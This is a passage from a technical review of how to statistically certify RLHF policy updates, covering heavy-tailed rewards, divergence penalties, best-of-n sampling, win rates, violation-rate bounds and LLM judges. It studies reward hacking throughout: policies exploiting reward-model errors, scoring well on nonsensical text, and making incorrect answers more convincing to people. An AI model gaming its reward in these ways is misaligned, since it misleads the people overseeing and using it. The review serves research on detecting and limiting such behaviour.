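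### What the theorems bound

Four of the methods come with high-probability bounds, and the truncated ratio comes with a bound on average error. They concern quite different quantities.

| Method | What the theorem bounds | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric median in PPO | the error of one gradient estimate | independent samples and a finite covariance |
| ROAM | the error of a policy's estimated return | a limit on a moment of the rewards, independent data, and either accurate, bounded ratios or a linear value function |
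| Clipped temporal-difference learning with policy updates | the gap between the best policy in the run and the optimal one | a known moment bound, linear value functions, and data that cover the optimal policy's actions |
| Dual-channel GRPO | the change in advantages when some rewards are altered | a limit on how many rewards are altered, and a condition on the distribution of the others |
| Truncated engine ratios | the error of a token-level gradient | bounded gradients and independent contributions |

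A more accurate gradient doesn't guarantee a better policy, because the step may be too long or the objective may differ from the expected reward. Li and colleagues state that their stability results don't imply in general that the policy improves when clipping can switch on or off.

ROAM's theorem comes closest to a certificate, because it bounds the error in estimating a given policy's expected return. If the user chooses the policy without looking at the evaluation data, such a bound could in principle serve as a held-out safety test. But the theorem gives the error only up to an unspecified constant factor. One version also multiplies the error by the largest density ratio between the policy being evaluated and the recorded data. For whole responses from a language model, the corresponding ratio could be astronomically large.

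The policy theorem of Cayci and Eryilmaz is strong in another way, since it compares the result with the best possible policy. However, it guarantees only that at least one policy produced during training is good, and doesn't identify which one. Halving the allowed gap from the best policy also takes about 64 times as much data when the variance is finite, and about 256 times as much when only moments up to order 1.5 are finite.

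A lab can still combine robust training with a real guarantee by clipping rewards during training and then testing the finished policy on fresh, unclipped scores. Robust training might make the policy more likely to pass, and its bias would not affect the test's error rate, because the proof for a held-out test holds for any training method. If the lab also clipped the test scores, it would certify the clipped mean, and the new policy in the example above could pass.

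Benchmark results don't replace this test, because a right-or-wrong benchmark can support a valid confidence interval only for accuracy on questions of the same kind. The reported variation between training runs also omits the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. At an accuracy of 75% on 500 questions, the standard error from that source alone is about 1.9 points, more than the 1.3 points the dual-channel method gained on its 500-question benchmark with Qwen and the learned reward. About 70% of that model's 4.0-point average gain came from the two smallest benchmarks, which have 30 and 40 questions. In an average run, the model solved two more problems on one and three more on the other.

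## Does a divergence penalty still limit reward gains when tails are heavy?

A lab can also try to limit the effect of an update without collecting test scores. If the new policy gives every response nearly the same probability as the reference policy does, its average reward should be nearly the same too. The KL penalty in RLHF relies on this idea. It works when the reward has a light tail under the reference policy, but it can fail when the tail is heavy, even if every average is known exactly.

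### The limit for light tails

Let μ be the mean reward under the reference policy π_ref. For any λ > 0, let π_λ be the policy whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref · exp(λr). For every policy π, the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π ‖ π_λ) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · E_π[r] + ln E_ref[exp(λr)]

The left side is never negative, so

E_π[r] − μ ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref)/λ + (1/λ) · ln E_ref[exp(λ(r − μ))]

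If the reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the logarithm on the right is at most λ²σ²/2. The whole right side is then at most KL/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ. This gives

E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π ‖ π_ref))

Mroueh (2024) proves this bound for language-model policies, regardless of the algorithm used, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, and Mroueh and Nitsure keep it in a later version of the paper. For normally distributed rewards, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective reaches the bound exactly. At a divergence of 10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), the largest possible gain is about 4.5 standard deviations. If the tail is closer to exponential, the bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence, so the possible gain grows faster but is still finite.

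The bound also limits decreases, and it applies to any quantity, including the true utility, which nobody observes. If utility is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, an update with a KL divergence of 0.02 can lower its average by at most 0.2σ, where σ is now the parameter for utility. This guarantee about what people want wouldn't require a reward model, but it depends on an assumption about how rare and how serious the worst responses are, which we can't confirm from the scores.

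### How a heavy tail breaks the limit

When the reward has a heavy tail, E_ref[exp(λr)] is infinite for every λ > 0, so the argument above gives no limit on the reward gain. An example shows that no such limit exists.

Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability t^(−3) for every t above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. Rewards above 10,000 have probability q = 10^(−12). The new policy raises this probability to p = 0.001 and otherwise keeps the relative probabilities of responses unchanged, both above and below 10,000. The divergence is

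KL = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02

Rewards above 10,000 average 15,000, so the mean reward rises by about 15. If the reward were normal with the same variance, its mean could rise by at most 0.17 at this divergence. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. Its last column gives the chi-squared divergence, E_ref[(ρ − 1)²], where ρ is the likelihood ratio of the new policy to the reference policy.

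| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence | Gain in mean reward | Largest gain for a normal reward | Chi-squared divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 14.9 | 1.3 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 15.0 | 0.17 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00029 | 15.0 | 0.021 | 100 million |

The KL divergence shrinks because it averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rather than the ratio itself. In the middle row the ratio is a billion, but its logarithm is only about 21, and it is weighted by a probability of one in a thousand. More generally, a policy that exceeds t with probability c/t raises the expected reward by at least about c, with a KL divergence of roughly (c/t) · ln(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. For an exponential tail, ln(1/q) grows in proportion to t, so the divergence stays near c. For a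 heavy tail such as this one, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. They first prove this for distributions of rewards and then extend it to language models. The extension works because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a model that chooses one token at a time can produce any distribution over finished texts. The KL-penalised objective therefore has no maximum for any penalty strength β.

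### What happens to the true utility

The gain of 15 could be real or consist entirely of errors. Kwa and colleagues show that if true utility V is light-tailed and the error X makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit while mean utility ends up no higher than the reference policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It happens because the light-tailed bound still applies to V, so V's possible gain goes to zero along with the KL divergence.

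They also prove that if utility V and error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's mean utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Because the two factors are independent, the first shifts the distribution of utility upwards as it would if there were no error. With normal distributions, the share of the reward gain that comes from utility is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). If the error's standard deviation is three times that of utility, that share is one tenth, but utility still keeps growing as the penalty weakens.

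The same contrast appears if one keeps only the responses that score above a threshold. In the table below, utility is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The independent error has either the t^(−3) tail from the example above or a normal distribution with the same variance.

| Share of responses kept | Mean utility with the heavy-tailed error | Mean utility with the normal error |
| --- | --- | --- |
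| Top 9.5% | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| Top 0.11% | 0.31 | 2.53 |
| Top 0.0001% | 0.03 | 3.75 |

Mild selection works about equally well in both cases. Strong selection with the heavy-tailed error mostly picks responses with large errors and ordinary utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that under such conditions the mean utility falls back to its original level as the threshold rises.

Whether the error is independent of utility matters as much as how heavy its tail is. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which utility is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But very high scores come almost entirely from responses with utility in that range, so the mean utility of the selected responses stays below 1 however strict the threshold. (The paper gives the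 limit of this mean as 0, but it should be 1, because a response with utility near 1 needs a smaller error to pass.) Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising against a reward model eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and utility explains that decline, since the reward models they measured looked mostly light-tailed.

### Divergences that penalise large ratios

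The chi-squared divergence was enormous in the example, and limiting it does limit the gain. The change in mean reward is E_ref[(ρ − 1)(r − μ)], so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ · √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation under the reference policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. This needs only a finite variance. For small, even changes in probability, χ² is about twice the KL divergence, so the bound nearly matches the sub-Gaussian one. If χ² can be at most 0.04, no policy in the example can gain more than 0.17. Moving probability to rewards above 10,000 would then gain only 0.003.

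Rényi divergence extends this to other orders α > 1:

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_ref[ρ^α]

It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and at α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy-Schwarz, gives

E_π[r] − μ ≤ (E_ref|r − μ|^s)^(1/s) · exp((α − 1)D_α/α), where s = α/(α − 1)

The reward therefore needs a finite moment of order s. If its tail falls like t^(−a), α must be above a/(a − 1). For a = 3, any α above 1.5 is enough, but for a = 1.5, α must be above 3. A chi-squared penalty, which has α = 2, then fails in the same way as KL, though more slowly. With a = 1.5 and χ² at most 0.04, a policy can gain 60 points by exceeding a reward of 100 million with probability 2 in 10 million.

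Zhang and colleagues prove a different bound for sub-Weibull rewards. If the centred reward r − μ has scale C and tail parameter θ, then

E_π[r] − μ ≤ C · (2^(1/θ) · [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2)

where c is a constant that depends on α and θ. The bound grows like a power of the divergence, whereas the Hölder bound grows exponentially, so it is much better for policies that have moved very far. It is less useful for small updates because it doesn't shrink to zero. With θ = 1/2 and α = 2, it still permits a gain of about 9C when the two policies are identical. For a Weibull reward with that θ, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound is tighter until D₂ reaches at least 14 nats or so.

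No bound of this form can hold for power laws. If a policy writes only responses with rewards above t, its likelihood ratio on those responses is t^a, so its Rényi divergence D_α is a · ln t at every order α. Its mean reward is above t = exp(D_α/a), so the gain grows exponentially with the divergence. Power-law tails therefore need the moment argument.

### Experiments with manufactured heavy tails

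Zhang and colleagues tested the Rényi penalty by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO. A small reward model supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger one not used in training supplied the "gold" reward. To make the proxy heavy-tailed, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the extremes, so at power 10 a score twice as large as another becomes 1,024 times as large. If the original scores are sub-Gaussian, the scores at power 10 are sub-Weibull with θ = 0.2.

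The researchers compared Rényi orders from 1, which is KL, to 10, all with β = 1. With the stretched rewards and a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved further away, while the proxy generally kept rising. With orders of 2 and above, the gold reward rose and levelled off. They saw the same pattern when they made the tails heavy by adding Weibull noise instead.

They say that they constructed these tails and don't claim that the original reward model has them. In a further experiment, they produced a tail through exploitation by training Qwen3-1.7B to find strings of tokens, including nonsensical text, that a Skywork reward model overrates. Under the KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier and the gold reward eventually declined. Penalties of orders 2 and 4 reduced the tail, and the gold reward approached a plateau.

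These results support the theory's main prediction, but they don't isolate what caused them. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the same β of 1 is a stronger penalty at order 10 than at order 1, which is KL. A stronger KL penalty might also have stopped the policy before the gold reward fell. GRPO also caps advantages, so the policy never receives the enormous rewards that the theorems concern, and the gold reward is only another model's score.

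### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats β · ln ρ, where ρ is the likelihood ratio, as the reward because the two differ only by a constant for each prompt under the optimal KL-penalised policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) replace ln ρ with ρ + ln ρ in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. This one-line code change corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

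The difference is large for highly rewarded responses. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal likelihood ratio can reach about exp(R/β) under the KL penalty, but only about 1 + R/β, up to constant factors, under the mixed penalty. With R = 10 and β = 1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues prove a high-probability guarantee about the true reward. The learned policy does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the reference policy covers well, so it can't fall far below the reference policy. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the family of policies contains the right one, and that rewards have a known range R. The error bound contains a factor of exp(2R), so the amount of data required grows like exp(4R), which is about 55 for a range of 1 point and 485 million for a range of 5. They note that this exponential dependence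 is intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry formula. The method can make training more cautious whatever the range, but the guarantee would be vacuous for rewards with rare, enormous values.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Many papers treated this expression as exact until *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is only an upper bound.

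Best-of-n can't reproduce the low-divergence strategy from the example, because it never makes a response more than n times as likely as before. Raising a probability from 10^(−12) to 0.001 would take a billion samples. To gain 15 points on the same reward, best-of-n needs about 1,800 samples and a KL divergence of about 6.5 nats, over 300 times that of the policy in the example.

Mroueh also shows that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Together with the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, this limits the gain to σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1) for any reward with a finite variance. With 1,800 samples the limit is 26, reasonably close to the actual gain of 15. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gain grows more slowly for sub-Weibull rewards, on the order of (ln n)^(1/θ).

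These results all limit the score, but the true quality can still fall. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n can be optimal under strong assumptions with a well-chosen n, but that it suffers from reward hacking when n is too large. It also proposes a more cautious selection rule whose performance doesn't decline with more samples. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is also optimal when the goal is to win comparisons, but is still prone to reward hacking when n is too large. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point at which further optimisation stops raising the true reward, and shows that the true reward can decline past this point even when it is bounded.

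A heavy tail doesn't always make best-of-n fail, because good responses may have the heavier tail. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose 5% of answers are correct, and their scores exceed t with probability t^(−3), compared with t^(−4) for incorrect answers. Then most of the answers scoring above t are correct once t exceeds 19, and the accuracy of best-of-n approaches 100% as n grows.

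Light tails can also lead to failure. If both groups have normal scores and the incorrect answers have a lower mean but a larger spread, best-of-n improves at first and eventually picks mostly wrong answers. Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest incorrect score catches up at about

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group, with c for correct and w for incorrect answers. With means 2 points apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this is about 3,000 samples. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, using six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had the larger variance. So the overall shape of the score distribution is a poor guide to whether more samples will help.

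Hsu and colleagues base their selection rule on the overall shape, estimated separately for each prompt. When the estimated tail is heavier, the rule moves from exponential weights, as under KL, towards linear weights, as under chi-squared. In their tests it reached higher true rewards than the purely cautious rule and avoided the decline that best-of-n showed. But heavy tails in their sense don't involve rare, enormous rewards, so these results don't test the theorems above.

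### Would training find such a policy?

Kwa and colleagues prove that a bad policy exists, but not that training will reach it. They point out that policies with high reward and almost no divergence are only one family of good solutions to the penalised objective. They think reward and divergence are more likely to both become very large, in which case utility might rise too.

Sampling is a further obstacle because reinforcement learning can't reinforce a response that is never sampled, and a response with probability 10^(−12) has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a billion samples. Training can still reach such a response through intermediate steps, as in the experiment that rewarded the word "the", where each additional repetition raised the score.

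Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about training that adjusts β to hold the KL divergence near a target. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploit is. Once the average score is enormous, lowering quality barely reduces it, whereas exploiting the error less often reduces it a great deal, so optimisation would tend to sacrifice quality.

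Actual reward models may not let a policy gain so much reward with so little divergence as in the power-law example, where the policy gains 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Most measured upper tails look light, and the search for high-scoring token sequences gives a more direct estimate of how much divergence an exploit requires. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if Llama wrote the best sequence they found 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be 13.35 nats and the mean score would rise by less than 0.03 points.

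Bounded rewards don't satisfy the theorem's premise. A reward with a range of width w is sub-Gaussian with σ at most w/2, so the gain is at most w · √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, this is 1 point for a range of 10, but 1,000 points for a range of 10,000. A cap of 10,000 also does little to limit gains under the penalised objective. If β is 100 points per nat in the example, a policy that always writes a response at the cap incurs a penalty of about 2,760 points and still scores more than 7,000 points above the reference policy after the penalty.

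## Can one certify a bounded quantity instead?

A lab can avoid assumptions about tails by certifying a quantity whose range it knows in advance, such as the share of comparisons the new policy wins. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a valid bound of useful width. But each such quantity omits something the mean reward includes, and none can reveal a kind of response missing from the sample.

### The win rate against the old policy

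To measure a win rate, one draws a prompt, samples a response from each policy, and asks which is better. A win for the new policy counts as 1, a tie as 1/2 and a loss as 0. If the new policy wins 52% of 4,000 independent comparisons, the one-sided 95% Hoeffding bound is

0.52 − √(ln 20 / 8,000) ≈ 0.5006

which is just enough to certify that it wins more than half the time. If there are no ties, an exact binomial calculation raises the bound to about 0.507. The comparisons do have to be independent. If four people judge each of 1,000 prompts, the safe approach is to average the four verdicts and count 1,000 samples, which doubles the Hoeffding margin.

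A win rate ignores how much better or worse a response is. The new policy in the earlier example scores 1 in 99% of cases and −200 in the rest, so its mean score is −1.01. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would still prefer its responses about 72% of the time to those of an old policy that always scores 0. A few dozen comparisons could certify the update even though it lowers the mean score.

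Win rates can also be cyclic. Suppose policy A's responses score 20, 40 or 90 with equal probability, B's score 10, 60 or 80, and C's score 30, 50 or 70. All three average 50, and the gaps are so wide that the higher score wins nearly every comparison. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 5 of 9 pairings. A lab could replace A with C, C with B, and B with A, certify an improvement each time, and end up with the policy it started with.

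In that example a single score explains every choice, but people's preferences can be cyclic too. In a Condorcet cycle, a majority prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third, and so on back to the first. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if there are no such cycles. They also prove that, under a standard model of random rankings with at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This result doesn't show how often a real policy would encounter a cycle. Measuring every candidate against the same fixed policy prevents cycles because each candidate gets a single number, but it no longer compares the new policy directly with the old one.

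An average win rate can also hide a loss on one kind of prompt. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) tested a loop in which a language model repeatedly edited a prompt for several categories of reasoning task. When the acceptance rule didn't compare each category with a fixed earlier level, performance on at least one category fell substantially at some point in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose. Checking each category separately widens the margin of error. With 4,000 comparisons spread over ten categories and the 5% error probability divided among them, the margin for each category is about 8 percentage points.

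### The share of responses above a cost threshold

For safety, a lab might instead choose a cost that no response should exceed and certify how often responses exceed it. Each response either violates the limit or doesn't, so an exact binomial bound applies. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives the standard construction, in which the upper bound is the largest violation rate that would still produce so few violations with probability at least δ. With no violations in 4,000 responses, the 95% bound is

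1 − 0.05^(1/4,000) ≈ 0.075%

One violation raises the bound to 0.12%. Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for rare events, because with no violations it gives a bound of 1.9%, about 26 times the earlier bound for no violations. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a Hoeffding-type bound to limit the probability of a hallucination. Such a bound works better for common failures than for very rare ones.

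A violation rate does not measure severity. If one violation can cost 10,000, a rate of 0.075% allows violations to add up to 7.5 to the mean cost. The policy with one response in 5,000 that costs 10,000 has a violation rate of 0.02%. A test that requires the rate to be below 0.1% would correctly pass this policy, even though its mean cost is above zero.

If the lab knows the cap, it can turn the violation rate into a bound on the mean cost. In that example, certifying a mean cost below zero this way takes about 23,000 responses without a violation at δ = 0.1. Any valid test needs at least that many, so counting violations doesn't reduce the amount of data that rare harm requires.

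A fixed threshold on a learned cost is also arbitrary, because Bradley-Terry scores are defined only up to an additive constant. One solution is to set the threshold at a high percentile of the old policy's costs, estimated on separate data. Adding a constant to every cost, or multiplying every cost by a positive constant, then doesn't change which costs exceed the threshold.

### A quantile of the cost

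Bounding a quantile reverses the violation test, because it fixes the probability and bounds the cost. The bound is one of the costs in the sample. In a sample of 4,000, about 40 costs should reach or exceed the policy's 99th percentile, and at least 30 do so with probability above 95%. The 30th-highest cost is therefore a valid 95% upper bound on the 99th percentile, whatever the distribution. For the 99.9th percentile, the bound is the highest cost in the sample. Beyond about the 99.925th percentile, the highest cost is too likely to fall below the percentile, and only a known cap on the cost gives a valid bound.

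This bound works with heavy tails because it leaves out all losses above the chosen percentile. In the example where one response in 5,000 has a very large loss, the 99th percentile is −1, and it would still be −1 if that loss were a billion.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that a limit on expected cost is often inadequate when tail risk matters, and proposes comparing entire cost distributions instead. Its criterion, first-order stochastic dominance, requires every quantile of the new policy's cost to be no higher than the reference policy's. This is a sensible training objective but hard to certify. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality covers all thresholds at once, and with 4,000 samples its one-sided 95% margin is 1.9 percentage points for each policy. On its own, the inequality can't rule out a catastrophic response in 1.9% of cases, whereas a test of one threshold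 with no violations in the same number of samples can bound the rate at 0.075%.

### The mean of a squashed or clipped reward

The last option is to compress the reward into a fixed range and certify its mean. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, do this for training with a method called Preference as Reward, which replaces the score r with

σ(r − r_ref)

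where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that people would prefer the new response, according to the reward model. If the reference responses come from the old policy, the mean of this squashed reward is a predicted win rate. It has the same 1.9-point Hoeffding margin with 4,000 samples, and it is just as insensitive to severity. Clipping scores to lie between −10 and 10 preserves magnitudes within that range, but the margin is 20 times as wide, at 0.39 points.

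Squashing rewards helped training. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the result with the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The length-controlled win rate was 70.8% with squashed rewards and 0.1% with raw ones. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of the mean gave 0%, so limiting rewards isn't enough alone. The clipping limits probably rose along with the scores, which would have let the policy keep gaining from the same exploit. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking. Squashing helped less with GRPO, which already caps advantages.

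Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons and preferred the trained policy's response 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to a GPT-5-nano judge's 68.5%. The comparisons came from checkpoints throughout training, so they are evidence that the judge is generally reliable but don't certify any particular policy.

### Was expected reward the right target?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that comparisons alone never justified the original aim of raising expected reward. Their argument offers a reply to the possible objection that all four options are second best to that aim. They require an evaluation to increase with p, the probability that people prefer the policy's response to a competitor's, and to weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only averages of h(p), where h is any strictly increasing function, meet both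 requirements.

With h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. With h(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), it is the expected reward up to a constant, if the Bradley-Terry formula holds. Whether enormous values are possible therefore depends on the choice of h, and comparisons can't determine which h is right. Raising p from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.0009 to the win rate but 2.3 points to the reward, and each further nine adds another 2.3.

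Bradley-Terry scores also have no natural unit of value. A gap in score measures how consistently people choose one response over another, which can differ greatly from how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, so the gap may be large even though the typo barely matters. If people split evenly between two pieces of medical advice, one of them dangerous, the gap would be zero. If expected reward doesn't measure expected benefit, certifying a bounded quantity instead loses less than it seems to.

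This is a good argument against treating a score of −200 as a measurement of harm, but severity still matters. A win rate counts a dull answer and a lethal one as one loss each, which is unacceptable for a safety test. A better way to include severity is to have people define levels of harm and assign a maximum penalty to each, then bound the rate of each level separately. The penalties then come from explicit judgement instead of a reward model's extrapolation. This can still require a large sample. If the worst level has a maximum penalty of 10,000 points, showing with 95% confidence that it contributes at most 1 point to the mean takes about 30,000 responses with no such case.

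### What a learned judge can certify about people

Choosing a bounded quantity avoids the statistical problem of heavy tails, but the verdicts may still come from a reward model or a language-model judge. The confidence bound then applies to those verdicts, just as the test by Chittepu and colleagues applies to a learned cost.

A judge that is accurate on the old policy's responses can be much worse on the new policy's. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas describes an error-regret mismatch, in which the reward model has a low average error on its training data but the policy that maximises it is bad. In one example, harmful answers have a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers are so rare in the training data that a reward model could wrongly score them highly with almost no increase in its average error, and the policy could then learn to produce them.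 The theorems concern the worst case, and Lukas notes that deep learning often does better.

For yes-or-no verdicts, there is a simple limit on how fast the error can grow. If the judge is wrong on a share e of the old policy's responses, its error rate on the new policy's is at most

e + √(χ² · e(1 − e))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the old one. With e at 1%, the limit is 3% for a χ² of 0.04 and 11% for a χ² of 1. This needs no assumption about tails, but it does need a reliable upper limit on χ², which is hard to obtain for long responses.

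*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses becomes statistically inconsistent as the policy moves away from its starting point. Periodically retraining the reward model with likelihood ratios improved results on summarisation and chat. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage, and give less weight to responses whose sign flips easily. They call the size of that change a certified radius, but it measures only stability, and a stable reward model can still be wrong.

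The error doesn't always grow noticeably. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy through 100 steps of training, with no sign of reward hacking. The policy was a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the tasks had answer keys, so every sample could be checked.

A lab can also certify the judge. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a high-probability bound on a judge's error rate for a particular distribution of prompts and responses, and the lab has to recompute it if deployment changes that distribution. Adding this bound to an upper bound on the violation rate measured by the judge gives a bound on the true violation rate. The probability that this combined bound fails is at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities. But if the bound on the judge's error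 rate is 2%, this method can't certify a violation rate below 2%.

### The price of fresh human comparisons

Asking people to compare the new policy's own responses with the old policy's avoids these problems. It also avoids the assumption that Tse and colleagues need to get from choices to rewards, because the certificate concerns the choices themselves. For a one-sided exact test at 95% confidence with an 80% chance of passing, the number of independent comparisons is about

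1.55 / d²

where d is the amount by which the true win rate exceeds 50%.

A judge can reduce this number without replacing people. Prediction-powered inference estimates the win rate as

(human average) + λ · (judge average on unlabelled pairs − judge average on human-labelled pairs)

The two judge averages have the same expectation, so a biased judge doesn't bias the estimate if λ is fixed in advance. It only makes the estimate less precise if λ is too large. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that a study that would need n human labels without a judge still needs at least n(1 − ρ²) with unlimited judge labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human ratings and the judge's predictions of them.

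*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. If wins and losses are about equally common in both GPT-5.2's judgments and people's, that agreement corresponds to a ρ² of 0.13. The table also includes a much better judge, with a ρ² of 0.7.

| True win rate | Human labels alone | With unlimited labels from a judge that agrees 68% of the time | With unlimited labels from a judge with ρ² of 0.7 |
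| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 15,500 | 13,400 | 4,600 |
| 52% | 3,900 | 3,300 | 1,200 |
| 55% | 620 | 540 | 190 |
| 60% | 155 | 135 | 46 |

At three minutes per comparison, 3,900 labels would take about 195 hours. That is practical for a major release but not for every training step.

Relying on judge labels alone is risky. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested intervals for three pairs of models on Chatbot Arena. For some combinations of judge and model pair, nominal 90% intervals from judge labels alone never contained the human win rate. Combining the judge labels with 41 to 49 human labels brought coverage back to roughly 90%, with intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. However, an ordinary interval from those human labels alone would have been about 0.25 wide, so the judges did not visibly improve precision.

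Choosing which pairs to show people can help more. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, send a pair to a person more often when the human verdict is hard to predict, and weight each label by the inverse of its selection probability. A minimum selection probability keeps these weights bounded, unlike the likelihood ratios of long responses. On Chatbot Arena, they needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 0.10 wide for how often a judge agrees with people, compared with about 1,100 for the next best method. Their intervals remain valid whenever the lab stops collecting labels, so they are wider than intervals for a fixed sample size. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar correction to certify which of several models people prefer, and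 can give a judge almost no weight where its predictions don't help.

Fresh comparisons still measure only what these raters choose. The two raters in the study by Fu and colleagues disagreed on 22% of pairs. The study also cites work by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF can make incorrect answers more convincing to people, so a certified win rate could also rise because incorrect answers had become more convincing.

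### Imperfect judges and rare violations

Judges are least useful for certifying that violations are very rare. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use human labels to estimate how often a judge catches real failures (TPR) and how often it raises false alarms (FPR). If the true failure rate is R, the judge flags a share

FPR + (TPR − FPR) · R

of all responses. The test compares the observed share with the share expected at the highest acceptable R, after allowing for uncertainty in both estimates.

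Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. It flags 2% of responses from a policy with no violations and 2.09% from a policy with a violation rate of 0.1%. Telling the two apart requires a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. Even with unlimited judge labels, people would have to label about 68,000 harmless responses to give a policy with no violations an even chance of being certified below 0.1%. If people read the policy's responses themselves, 3,000 responses without a violation are enough to certify a rate below 0.1%.

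The formula for the test's threshold also has a familiar weakness when the human-labelled sample contains few violations. If there are three and the judge catches them all, the estimated variance of the catch rate is zero, and the threshold is computed as if the judge were certain to catch every violation. A judge that catches only half of all violations would still catch all three one time in eight.

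People can still use a judge to find likely violations, then confirm and count them. But to bound the number of violations the judge misses, they also have to read a random sample of the responses it didn't flag. Certifying that fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged responses are violations again requires reading about 3,000 of them without finding one.

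## What happens when many updates are tested one after another?

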